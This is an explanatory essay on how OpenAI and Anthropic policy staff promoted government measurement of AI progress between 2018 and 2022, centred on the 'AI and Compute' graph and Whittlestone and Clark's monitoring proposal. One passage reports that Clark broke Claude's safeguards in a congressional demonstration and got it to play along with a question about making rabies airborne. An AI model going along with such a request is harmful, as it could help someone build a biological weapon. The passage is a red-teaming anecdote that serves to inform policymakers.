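# Measuring AI progress as a way to influence government: OpenAI and Anthropic policy staff, 2018–2022

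## Who the policy staff were and what they could hope to influence

Between 2018 and 2022, policy staff at two American AI companies, OpenAI and later Anthropic, spent much of their effort tracking how fast AI was improving. They publicised the figures and urged governments to hire people and build tools to measure progress themselves. They hoped that better-informed governments would make better decisions about AI. "Policy staff" here means the people whose job was policy research and dealing with governments, not the researchers who built the systems.

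### The two companies

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to make money from it, and named donors, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, who had together committed $1 billion. Non-profit status probably helped its policy staff in Washington, since they had no obvious product to defend. In April 2018 Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, described OpenAI to a House of Representatives subcommittee as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). OpenAI later created a profit-making arm to raise investment, and in June 2019 Clark described it to the House science committee as "an artificial intelligence research and development company" (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*,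 2019).

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. AI Business counted eleven of them in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, OpenAI's former vice-president of safety and policy, became president. Anthropic described itself as a safety and research company, but it was a business with investors from the start.

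### What a policy team did

Clark thought that most technology companies did policy badly, as he explained in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview recorded in February 2019 by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Usually, he said, a former politician or lobbyist talks to government, an engineer talks to the lobbyist, and neither understands the other's world. Clark called himself a translator. He spent perhaps half his time explaining to policymakers the technical trends and where the technology might go over the next four to five years. He found that few other people gave them a coherent technical account of that period.

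The policy team also tried to influence OpenAI itself. On the day of that interview, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early program for generating text, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Policy staff helped shape the decision and the publicity. Clark compared the approach to a lawnmower company starting its press campaign by saying that its mower leaks a little oil. He hoped that reporters who already thought such flaws went unreported would start a better discussion. A later OpenAI job advert, *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, defined "policies" to include industry norms and safety requirements as well as laws. Judging what these teams achieved therefore means looking at company practice as well as governments.

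### The people

Before working in AI, Clark was a journalist who covered distributed computing, quantum computers and AI research for *The Register* and *Bloomberg BusinessWeek*. By 2019 he was OpenAI's policy director, and he then co-founded Anthropic and became its head of policy. He is now its head of public benefit, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. Alongside these jobs he helped to start the AI Index, a Stanford project that gathers yearly data on AI, and co-chaired its steering committee. He also co-chaired a working group on classifying AI systems at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. In his spare time he wrote *Import AI*, a newsletter with more than 25,000 readers by 2022. An official might therefore hear much the same message about measurement from Clark as a company's representative,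 as the co-chair of an academic project or as a fellow adviser.

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI's policy team in 2018, after a doctorate in the social study of science and technology at Arizona State University, a research post at Oxford and a spell at the US Department of Energy. He stayed when others left for Anthropic, became head of policy research, and ended as senior adviser on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he says his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming (inviting outsiders to look for dangerous flaws) and drove its first system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. According to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* page, he now runs an institute for verifying and evaluating AI.

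Danny Hernandez was a technical researcher, not a member of the policy staff, but much of their evidence came from him. He had worked as a data scientist at Twitch and advised the charitable funder Open Philanthropy on forecasting. At OpenAI he joined Foresight, a safety team of mostly former physicists who studied the broad trends behind AI progress. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that Clark argued that governments should measure AI, while Foresight produced worked examples in the hope that officials would begin tracking the same things. Hernandez later moved to Anthropic. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding, it listed "AI & Compute", a study Hernandez had co-written at OpenAI, among its team's earlier achievements.

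Deep Ganguli trained as a computational neuroscientist and was the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the home of the AI Index. He then started, and still leads, Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how the company's models affect people who use them.

Jess Whittlestone worked outside the laboratories. She studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford, took a doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick, and advised British government departments on their use of data while at the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public policy. From 2018 she held research posts at Cambridge. In a 2021 interview there, CSER's *Meet the Researcher*, she recalled that policymakers had been keen to use machine learning without really understanding what it could do. Four months later, she and Clark published a paper asking governments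 to build their own means of monitoring AI. She later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

### Research, lobbying and advocacy

Policy research is the study of which laws, company rules or professional norms would work, and it usually produces a report. An early example is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which covers how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI. Brundage led the work from Oxford, and OpenAI staff helped write the report.

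Lobbying is contact with lawmakers or officials, on behalf of an employer or client, to influence their decisions. US federal law requires organisations that do enough of it to register and report their spending, though testimony to a congressional committee does not count. By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic did almost no lobbying before 2023. Izaguirre's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* reports that OpenAI had still not registered in mid-2023, after Congress had already held hearings on AI. In the first quarter of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

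Regulatory advocacy means publicly asking lawmakers for binding duties on AI developers, with penalties for breaking them. It does not require a lobbyist, and lobbyists can also oppose such duties. Supporting a bill is not always regulatory advocacy. In 2019 Clark publicly supported the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would have given more money to a government measurement agency. The provision he praised would have placed no obligation on OpenAI or any other developer.

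Brundage made a similar distinction when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He wanted to do advocacy as well as research, because on some questions the ideas already existed and only awareness or political will was missing. He also said that people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from industry, given the money at stake, and that working at OpenAI had surely biased him somewhat.

Any such activity rests on a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how it is supposed to produce the intended outcome. A road-safety charity that publishes crash figures, for instance, may expect newspapers to print them, voters to complain and councils to redesign junctions. If one of those steps fails, even good figures change nothing. On his website, Clark gives a very short theory of change for AI. He believes that once people have made fast-moving technology understandable to a large public, "we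 will naturally build the infrastructures necessary to maintain stability". The word "naturally" stands in for several steps, and most disagreement about the strategy concerns them.

### The vocabulary of measurement

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, for example by testing whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes with women than with men. The definition comes from Douglas Hubbard, whose book *How to Measure Anything* had also influenced Hernandez. It deliberately includes rough figures, as long as they leave people less uncertain than before. Monitoring means repeating measurements over time so that people can see changes and act on them, as governments do with inflation.

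A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare AI systems. In ImageNet, the best-known benchmark of the 2010s, a program assigns five possible labels to a photograph. The right label was among the five about 72% of the time in 2010 and more than 97% by 2017. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. In 2019 Clark told Congress that the compute used for leading systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, while ordinary improvement in computer chips would have produced a 12-fold rise over the same period.

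An information asymmetry exists when companies know much more about their systems than the governments that would oversee them. In 2018, Clark gave the example of self-driving cars, whose developers kept performance figures secret as commercial property, so outsiders could not tell how quickly the cars were improving.

### The governments they dealt with

The United States had no general law on AI. Companies that used AI still had to obey laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product safety. Members of Congress proposed narrow bills, such as Senator Ben Sasse's attempt to outlaw malicious deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos), which did not pass. But no federal statute required a developer to test a general-purpose AI system before releasing it, and no agency had the job of checking. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark still wrote of "mostly unregulated markets".

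In both testimonies, Clark had in mind the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST develops measurements and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice, and it does not regulate. In 2019, for example, NIST staff evaluated more than a hundred face recognition systems, including commercial ones, and published evidence that accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups, but they had no power to make a company fix its product or take it off the market.

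Legislatures had few people who could judge technical claims for themselves. In 1995 Congress had closed its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, after 23 years and more than 700 reports, and in 2018 Clark wondered whether it should be revived. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service did some work on AI, and Clark had taken part in a GAO study. Still, he told 80,000 Hours that political staffers in every country he had visited wanted more to read about AI. He acknowledged that he had a newsletter to promote, but his account fits what Whittlestone had seen in Britain.

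In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts European Union legislation, proposed the AI Act. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to test and document them before sale, and set large fines for violations. Within two weeks, Whittlestone and her Cambridge colleagues published a comment whose title, as listed on Leverhulme CFI's *Jess Whittlestone* page, includes the words "an historic opportunity". The Act did not become law until 2024.

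An American official whom Clark persuaded in 2019 could fund measurement, run a competition or convene experts, but could not impose a duty on OpenAI unless Congress passed a new law. European Union officials, by contrast, were debating the wording of binding rules from the spring of 2021.

### The main documents, by date

- **18 April 2018:** Clark's testimony to a House oversight subcommittee, which includes a call for government to measure AI progress.
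- **May 2018:** *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei, Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI, on the growth of compute since 2012.
- **26 June 2019:** Clark's testimony to the House science committee, with a proposal for a public "weather forecasting service" for AI.
- **April 2020:** *Improving Verifiability in AI Development*, by Brundage and colleagues, on how developers can back up claims about their systems.
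- **May 2020:** *AI and Efficiency*, by Hernandez and Tom Brown, on how better algorithms reduce the compute that a task needs.
- **3 March 2021:** the AI Index's 2021 report, which Clark presented at Stanford.
- **21 April 2021:** the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act.
- **August 2021:** *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, by Whittlestone and Clark.
- **June 2022:** *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, on which abilities of AI systems developers can and cannot foresee.

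## The case for measuring AI progress and publicising it

Clark and his colleagues believed that good measurements of AI progress would lead to better policy, but they never set out the whole argument in one place. In March 2023 Clark wrote that Anthropic's policy team still had not published an overview of its work. Parts of the argument appear in testimonies, blog posts, an interview and a Twitter thread. The argument has five steps, each of which can fail.

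1. Researchers gather results scattered across many papers and turn them into one trend. Developers have to publish enough detail for this, and the quantity has to bear on something officials should care about.
2. The researchers publish the trend as a graph that a busy non-specialist can understand. Reporters and readers then have to pass it on without distorting it.
3. Policy staff take the graph to officials and explain it. Officials must give them time, and must trust people whose employers have a stake in the subject.
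4. Officials come to expect faster progress than before. They have to be willing to change their minds, and the trend has to be a fair guide to the future.
5. Officials change budgets and priorities. For that they need a specific proposal and the power to adopt it.

If each of the five steps independently worked 70% of the time, all five would work about 17% of the time. A defender of the approach would answer that an attempt takes few resources, and that policy staff can try again with every new graph and every new official.

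### Why Clark wanted officials to measure for themselves

In April 2018 Clark told the House subcommittee that AI's capabilities determine its threats and opportunities, so the speed of progress sets the conditions under which governments make policy. He used job forecasts to show how little anyone knew. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs by 2020 and create 2 million, while Gartner, a consultancy, expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million. Congress could hardly plan retraining programmes when forecasters disagreed about whether jobs would rise or fall, and Clark asked in particular for AI's effect on the workforce to be measured.

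He listed other gaps besides the secrecy of self-driving car companies. Robotics researchers had no standard settings for comparing robots. Officials had little information about where governments and companies were using AI, and few people were checking in a coordinated way whether it was ready for fields such as healthcare. A year later, after more than two years of collecting such data for the AI Index, Clark told the House science committee that people mostly learned of an AI system in use from a vendor's press release, a news report or a leak. The first step of the chain was therefore already difficult for anything that companies did not choose to publish.

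In 2018 Clark wanted government to have more people measuring AI as well as more data. If more officials spent their time on measurement, he argued, more of them would understand how AI was changing and could write good policy. He added that however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the surest way for Congress to reach a correct view was to learn about the subject itself. This is hard to dismiss as self-serving, since he was telling Congress to depend less on witnesses like him. It also addresses the weakness in the third step, where officials have to trust a company's graph. But an agency can only learn for itself if it can get the data, and Clark did not ask Congress to make companies hand it over.

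On 13 June 2019, Clark testified on deepfakes to the House intelligence committee. He said that AI's capabilities typically advance faster than policymakers can respond, and that nobody can respond quickly to something they do not know about. He asked how good the latest systems were at making fakes and how good others were at spotting them, and answered "we don't know!" Researchers had many ways of scoring fakes but had not agreed on one. Clark argued that shared measures would let officials fit their policies to what the technology could already do and what it was likely to do later.

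Two weeks later, in the comparison that best sums up his position, he told the science committee that the country needed "the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI, so that people could spot problems and opportunities before they arrived. A weather service runs all the time at public expense, and people can use its forecasts without knowing any meteorology. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because neither a weather service nor a law can change the weather, whereas companies can change what they build and Congress can require them to.

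Clark saw another benefit in having expert officials. He told the science committee that companies avoid hard questions with governments partly because they fear that officials without technical knowledge will misunderstand them and make bad policy. On this view, measuring AI progress helps officials learn the field and ask better questions, and it makes companies more willing to answer frankly. Clark explained in a footnote that he could be so blunt because OpenAI had no commercial products, and so no business that regulation might harm. That stopped being true when OpenAI began selling access to its models.

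### GPT-2 and the evidence OpenAI lacked

Between the two years' testimonies, OpenAI made the same request to governments in general in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On familiar topics, it wrote reasonable passages about half the time. OpenAI feared misuses including fake news, spam and impersonation.

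Near the end of the post, OpenAI asked governments to consider monitoring the spread and social effects of AI more systematically, and measuring how its capabilities progressed. It argued that this could give AI laboratories and governments "a better evidence base" for decisions about publishing research and about AI policy. Measurement was therefore meant to improve companies' decisions as well as those of governments.

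GPT-2 illustrated the need for measurement. Clark told the intelligence committee in June that OpenAI had not known how to gather evidence about the threat systematically, or how to weigh it against the program's value to other scientists. When OpenAI released a larger version that May, it considered how easily different people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build an equivalent, and whether anyone was already misusing such programs. It said it remained uncertain about some of these factors. A public body that tracked them might have improved the decision.

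OpenAI devoted only two sentences to this request to governments, though, and did not name an agency, a budget or a first task. Judged by the fifth step, the request gave officials a reason to act but nothing in particular to do. Clark's testimony four months later was more specific.

### A worked example: "AI and Compute"

The policy staff's most important evidence was a graph from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which came out four weeks after Clark's first testimony. Hernandez and Dario Amodei led the work. Their team named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They measured compute because it was by far the easiest to count.

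They selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had published enough detail for an estimate. Where possible, they counted the additions and multiplications needed to train each system. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their theoretical maximum. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

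The two methods gave similar estimates for AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. Its five to six days of training on two graphics chips gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting the operations directly gives 0.0054. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program at the top of the graph, used more than 300,000 times as much computation.

The 12-fold rise that Clark set against this in June 2019 comes from Moore's law, the long-standing tendency of computer chips to double in capability at regular intervals, which he took to be 18 months. The two figures are enough to work out how fast compute was growing:

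- 300,000 is about 2 to the power 18.2, so training compute doubled about 18.2 times.
- 12 is about 2 to the power 3.58. At 18 months for each doubling, 3.58 doublings take 64.5 months, or about 5.4 years.
- 64.5 months divided by 18.2 doublings is about 3.5 months for each doubling.

This matches what OpenAI first published. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, against 18 months for Moore's law, and a 12-fold increase at the Moore's law rate. The line of best fit gave 3.43 months. Clark's written testimony described the period a little loosely as "the past six years". Over six full years, doubling every 18 months produces a 16-fold rise, and 300,000-fold growth would mean doubling about every four months.

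OpenAI later corrected the opening of the post to give a doubling time of 3.4 months, compared with two years for Moore's law. At that slower rate, the rise would have been 7-fold. The correction strengthened OpenAI's case by raising the ratio between the two increases from 25,000 to about 43,000.

The estimates were rough, and the team aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, but no plausible error would bring the doubling time near 18 months. Even if it had underestimated AlexNet's compute threefold and overestimated AlphaGo Zero's threefold, the true rise would be about 33,000-fold, or 15 doublings, and compute would still have doubled every 4.3 months.

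### What the graph was meant to make an official believe

Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues in 2020 that OpenAI wrote the post for everyone who makes decisions, from chief executives to politicians. Clark and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, then both testified about AI to congressional committees, which Hernandez called "the last mile".

Hernandez chose a measured trend over an expert's forecast because he saw people talking past each other about AI. Some called it the most important technology in the world because of what it might do. Others discussed only what it could already do and regarded forecasting as unscientific. The second group can accept a measurement because it is about the present, and anyone can extend the trend and ask what would stop it. Hernandez said people accept this more easily than a prediction from a panel of skilled forecasters.

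The publishing step worked quickly. A day after the release, Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) reported the doubling time and the contrast with Moore's law in the trade press. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes being blown away by the analysis and at first taking it as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. This is an example of the fourth step, though it involved a reader who already followed the subject, not a congressional staffer.

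Clark drew two lessons for the science committee. The first was that AI might progress faster than people's intuitions suggested, since people are bad at grasping what a 300,000-fold increase means. Such an increase turns one second into three and a half days, compared with 12 seconds for a 12-fold increase. The second was that the weaknesses of AI systems would probably grow with the compute used to train them, unless researchers found smarter algorithms and someone governed the developers better. The message for officials was that the modest failures of current systems were a poor guide to the next few years, and that waiting for a visible problem would mean acting late. OpenAI's post also ends its forecast with a call to get ahead of the trends.

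In an update to the post, the team used older results to find that compute for AI had doubled roughly every two years from 1959 to 2012 and had then grown much faster. Since some research was becoming very expensive, they asked policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, and noted in a footnote that OpenAI had already asked Congress for this. Hernandez thought the clearest lesson a government could draw from the graph was that university researchers were falling so far behind companies that they would soon be unable to check the companies' work. "I want academics to have particle accelerators too," he said.

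### What the graph could not show

The graph's vertical axis measured compute, an input to AI development, so it did not show what any system could do. The team conceded that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. They also said that within many fields more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, but the graph did not provide evidence for that.

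An appendix to the post lists important results that needed little compute, including *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Training that model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 16 times AlexNet's total, in a period when the record for training compute rose 300,000-fold. OpenAI built GPT-2 on the transformer less than two years later. An official who watched only the record would have missed the design behind the systems that policymakers later worried about most.

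Hernandez said the analysis showed only that compute was worth attention and easy to measure, not that it mattered more than algorithms or data. It also left open whether progress would speed up. If compute had been driving progress and was about to become unaffordable, the same graph would be a reason to expect a slowdown. He had moved modestly towards expecting faster progress, but thought that readers' conclusions would depend on what they already believed. His next project, with Tom Brown, measured progress in algorithms and found that by 2020 developers needed 25 times less compute to match AlexNet. He argued that, combined with the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs by 2018, this gave an effective increase of 7.5 million times.

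OpenAI also acknowledged that the graph could not show how long the trend would last, but argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop soon. It estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars to buy, against a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, so absolute limits were "far away". But if compute grew ten-fold a year while chips halved in price every two years, the hardware bill would grow seven-fold a year, and a bill of $5 million would reach $1 trillion in a little over six years.

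The 3.4-month doubling did not last. Ganguli and his colleagues at Anthropic estimated that training a leading model in early 2022 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million. If the 2018 trend had continued, even a run that cost $100,000 in May 2018 would have had a successor costing about $150 million by then. Later researchers treat the trend as specific to one period. A report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also called *AI and Compute*, dates it to 2012–2018 and examines how much longer computing power can drive progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now tracks compute together with the data and algorithms that OpenAI left out in 2018, and studies when each trend might end, as its director explains in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024).

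Clark had allowed for this in 2019, when he told Congress that economic forces could alter the trend. The episode even supports his argument for a permanent service, because a graph published once goes out of date, and officials who saw it in 2019 needed someone to tell them when the trend changed. It also shows the risk of persuading people with a single striking number. Compute continued to grow quickly, but anyone who expected it to double every three and a half months would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten within a few years.

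### Anthropic's briefing narrative

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) later put the graph into a fuller argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They said they wanted to help policymakers who wished "to understand and regulate AI systems". Clark was the last of the paper's many listed authors and its corresponding author.

They began with scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model's average error will fall as developers add compute, data and parameters. A company can use these laws to estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be overall. That makes investment less risky, so more companies will build larger models.

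Particular abilities are much harder to predict. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time at any size below 6 billion parameters, 8% of the time at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion. Smaller versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, did little better than guessing on a broad multiple-choice test, but the largest scored 60%. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are far easier to predict than any given day. Clark's forecasting service could likewise tell officials that models were going to improve, but would have much more trouble telling them which dangerous skill would appear and when.

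The team asked models of different sizes to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, a use that the team itself objected to and that nobody had designed the models for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts used. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders 2.21 times as often as white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. A developer could therefore release a model without knowing that it could make such predictions or how biased they would be.

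This argument was better suited to persuading officials than the 2018 graph, which showed a trend in compute but not what followed from it. Ganguli and colleagues argued that investment would continue because average performance was predictable, and that somebody had to keep testing models because the details were not. They reused the 300,000-fold figure and added a chart showing a steady fall in universities' share of compute-heavy results. Their recommendations included public computing for academics, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and government measurement of the systems in use. To make public computing look affordable, they compared the $1–10 million cost of a leading model with the $5 billion cost of the Large Hadron Collider.

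The argument is weak on how often the sudden jumps happen. From experience, the team thought they happened in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare", and it called for a systematic study. An official briefed in 2022 therefore heard a few well-chosen examples and an admission that nobody had systematically counted the jumps.

By Clark's account, Anthropic's policy team drew on this paper when briefing policymakers. In March 2023 a commenter online asked what the team did, and a colleague posted Clark's reply for him. The first main job he listed was teaching policymakers about scaling trends and how they relate to safety. He said that he and Ganguli "basically co-wrote" the paper and were "generally briefing out a lot of the narrative in here". The team also pressed for a few particular measures, mostly on testing and research computing, and answered officials who approached it,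 whose numbers had jumped since ChatGPT launched a few months earlier.

Clark's reply explains how he meant to get officials to trust a company's briefers, as the third step requires. The team tried to give impartial advice, including facts that did not flatter Anthropic. When he demonstrated the company's Claude model to the congressional AI caucus, he also broke its safeguards, and he recalled getting it to play along with a question about making rabies airborne. The team took nearly every meeting, however junior the official or small the country. Clark expected that as the stakes rose, officials would listen most to the laboratories that had "showed up" before it was in their strategic interest. He seems to have sincerely wanted officials to be well informed, but he was also describing how a company earns influence that it can later use for other purposes.

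### From changed expectations to changed budgets

Clark described the method in August 2022, in a Twitter thread that offered one opinion about AI policy for every "like". He wrote that quantifying something was one of the most effective ways to advocate for it, and that he spent 30% of his life turning figures from research papers into graphs because he knew no better way to change policy than to "create facts, then push them into the discourse". He thought he had gained a decent amount of influence simply by turning up and working on measurement and monitoring for years. By contrast, he saw much policy work at large technology companies as getting governments to look in one direction and away from another area of progress (Clark, 2022).

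"Creating" facts in this sense means choosing what to measure. The figures in "AI and Compute" were sound, but OpenAI chose compute because it was easy to measure, and a graph of the number of people harmed by AI would have brought a different fact into the discussion. Publicising measurements therefore tends to favour subjects that can be measured. Clark described a similar effect in the thread, where he wrote that people talked so much about immediate problems such as bias partly because they could measure and audit them, while many long-term problems went undiscussed because nobody knew what to do about them.

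The thread also contains some of the best evidence against the later steps of the chain. Clark wrote that many people in AI policy assumed no machine-learning system could be truly intelligent, and did not change their minds when the systems improved. A random event might also give a politician a strong opinion about AI that no further evidence would change. Clark described repeating basic points, such as that universities were losing ground to industry, and wrote that "everyone will agree with you and nothing will happen for years". An official can accept the trend and the forecast and still have no reason to reallocate money this year.

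Hernandez had identified part of what was missing two years earlier, in a remark about forecasting in general. He said people argue about how likely an event is when they should first decide how likely it would have to be to change what they do. He called this threshold a decision boundary, and thought it extremely useful and often neglected. A government could decide, for example, to fund public testing once there was a 1% chance of some dangerous capability within ten years, and to require testing at 10%. New measurements would then have consequences agreed in advance. Neither "AI and Compute" nor Clark's testimonies of 2018 and 2019 proposed such a boundary, so a member of Congress who believed every figure in them could still reasonably ask for another year of data.

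## The 2021 argument that governments need their own monitoring capacity

In August 2021 Whittlestone and Clark published a paper on how governments could monitor AI, since a graph of AI progress can change what officials expect without showing them what to set up in response. Clark had compared government monitoring to a public weather service, and the paper describes a government-run service that might have permanent staff, data and tools. In issue 265 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark told readers about the paper and asked those who worked in government to get in touch, because he wanted "to help make this happen".

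### Why governments kept falling behind

Whittlestone and Clark start by arguing that companies develop and release AI systems faster than governments can respond in their usual ways. They cite David Collingridge, whose 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* argued that societies can easily control a technology only before they understand its effects.

They then give four cases in which AI had recently caught governments unprepared. Private companies such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition widely. Deepfakes had become easier to make. Image and language programs already in use showed harmful biases. Recommendation systems on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites were, in their view, radicalising people. They argue that data would have made many of these cases "more tractable", but do not claim that it would have settled any of them.

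Some of the cases support the argument better than others. Officials could have followed deepfakes by reading research papers, since academics published their methods and scores. The evidence about what YouTube recommended to whom was on YouTube's own computers, not in published papers.

Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark consider too ad hoc and too slow. They accept that a panel can be the best source when little is known or a field has just changed quickly. But a government needs continuous monitoring to notice such changes, and so to know when to call a panel and what to ask it.

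Their last premise is that the AI sector already produces much of the data that governments need. Researchers score image recognition on ImageNet and artificial images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They also publish most papers free online, so anyone can count how many people are working on a topic. The technologies that troubled governments in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, and officials could have followed their progress. Scaling laws gave a rough idea of systems that nobody had yet built, much as Moore's law had let earlier planners estimate how much computing power a given sum would buy in a given year.

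This premise is weaker than it looks, because researchers design benchmarks for their own purposes. The European Commission's AI Watch project, which monitored AI for policymakers, found that benchmarks and competitions were behind much recent progress, but that officials could not learn what AI could do from them alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, cites that finding in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) and adds that a system can score well simply because its developers trained it, deliberately or not, on the test questions. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that developers now organise their work around public tests, and that a measure becomes less informative as they optimise for it. A government that relied on existing scores would therefore have needed staff who could tell when a score no longer meant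 much.

### What the state would own

Whittlestone and Clark conclude that governments should run the measurement effort themselves, choosing its objectives and keeping the core infrastructure (combined datasets, search tools and indexes). Governments could still pay universities or companies to do particular jobs, especially those that need deep technical knowledge. For example, officials who need to know how convincing artificial images have become could hire researchers to read the research papers and extract the scores.

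Whittlestone and Clark give several reasons for keeping control inside government. Officials who set the questions are more likely to get useful answers. The work also trains public servants who can advise other departments and talk to companies and academics on better terms, a benefit Clark had described to Congress in 2018. A government that owns its tools can also use them on a new subject without negotiating a new contract. They would also accept organisations with close ties to government, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory or MITRE, an American non-profit that does technical work for federal agencies.

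Whittlestone and Clark say openly that measurement would give governments influence as well as knowledge. A government that knows which systems are in use and how well they work can take part in arguments over what researchers should measure.

### What governments would measure, and why

The paper divides the subject into AI systems that people already use and capabilities that researchers are still developing.

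The paper proposes that governments continuously monitor systems in use for harm. Its main example is facial recognition, where one-off audits had already exposed uneven accuracy. Companies constantly update their systems with new data, so a product that passes a test may fail it months later. Where no good test exists, a government could pay for one, for instance by commissioning recordings of regional accents to check whether speech recognition works for the whole country.

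For new capabilities, officials would follow research activity and results. The AI Index found that computer vision accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020. An analyst who noticed this could check scores on the main vision tests and consider which products were likely to follow and whom they might harm. The analyst could also check harder variants of a test, such as ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that AI systems tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. If scores on ordinary ImageNet rise while scores on the variants lag, image recognition is improving faster than its reliability in unfamiliar conditions.

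Some fields, such as robotics, lack good tests. Robots are expensive to run, they break, and physical surroundings differ between laboratories. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended the contest because it was disappointed with the progress. They suggest that governments could support tests of this kind, since advances in robotics affect jobs and military power.

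Officials would also track the inputs to AI development, such as compute, data, funding and skilled people, which sometimes indicate progress before test scores do.

The paper lists six uses for all this information:

- **Checking compliance.** A regulator can test whether a system on the market still meets a legal standard.
- **Ranking products.** A public list of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, like America's Energy Star labels for appliances, would help buyers and put pressure on companies.
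- **Standardising assessments.** Agreed measures of safety, fairness and robustness would make it clearer what an impact assessment has to contain.
- **Comparing countries.** A government could see where its own researchers lead or lag.
- **Directing research money.** A field with fast progress and few researchers may deserve more funding. One with many papers and little progress may need a different kind of help.
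- **Early warning.** Officials could notice developments that were likely to affect society before products reached the public.

Ranking conflicts with early warning because a ranking works by making companies try to raise their scores, which makes the scores a poorer guide to what their systems can do. A government that wanted both would probably need two sets of tests and would have to keep one secret. The paper does not discuss this.

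### Compute as an early warning, step by step

Compute is the example closest to the policy staff's earlier work. Whittlestone and Clark argue that for some systems, such as language models, the compute used in development is directly related to the potential for benefit and harm. A government that knew where large amounts of compute were in use would learn early which companies were likely to build very capable systems.

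The paper proposes that officials read research papers and estimate the compute behind each result, as Amodei and Hernandez had done at OpenAI. For a language model, an analyst can often make the estimate from two published numbers, the model's parameter count and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, needs about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or 2,100 petaflop/s-days. That is slightly more than AlphaGo Zero, which topped OpenAI's 2018 graph.

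A small government team could keep the register and hire outside researchers to fill it in. Over a few years the register would show which companies ran the largest training jobs, how fast the largest jobs were growing, and whether universities could still afford comparable work.

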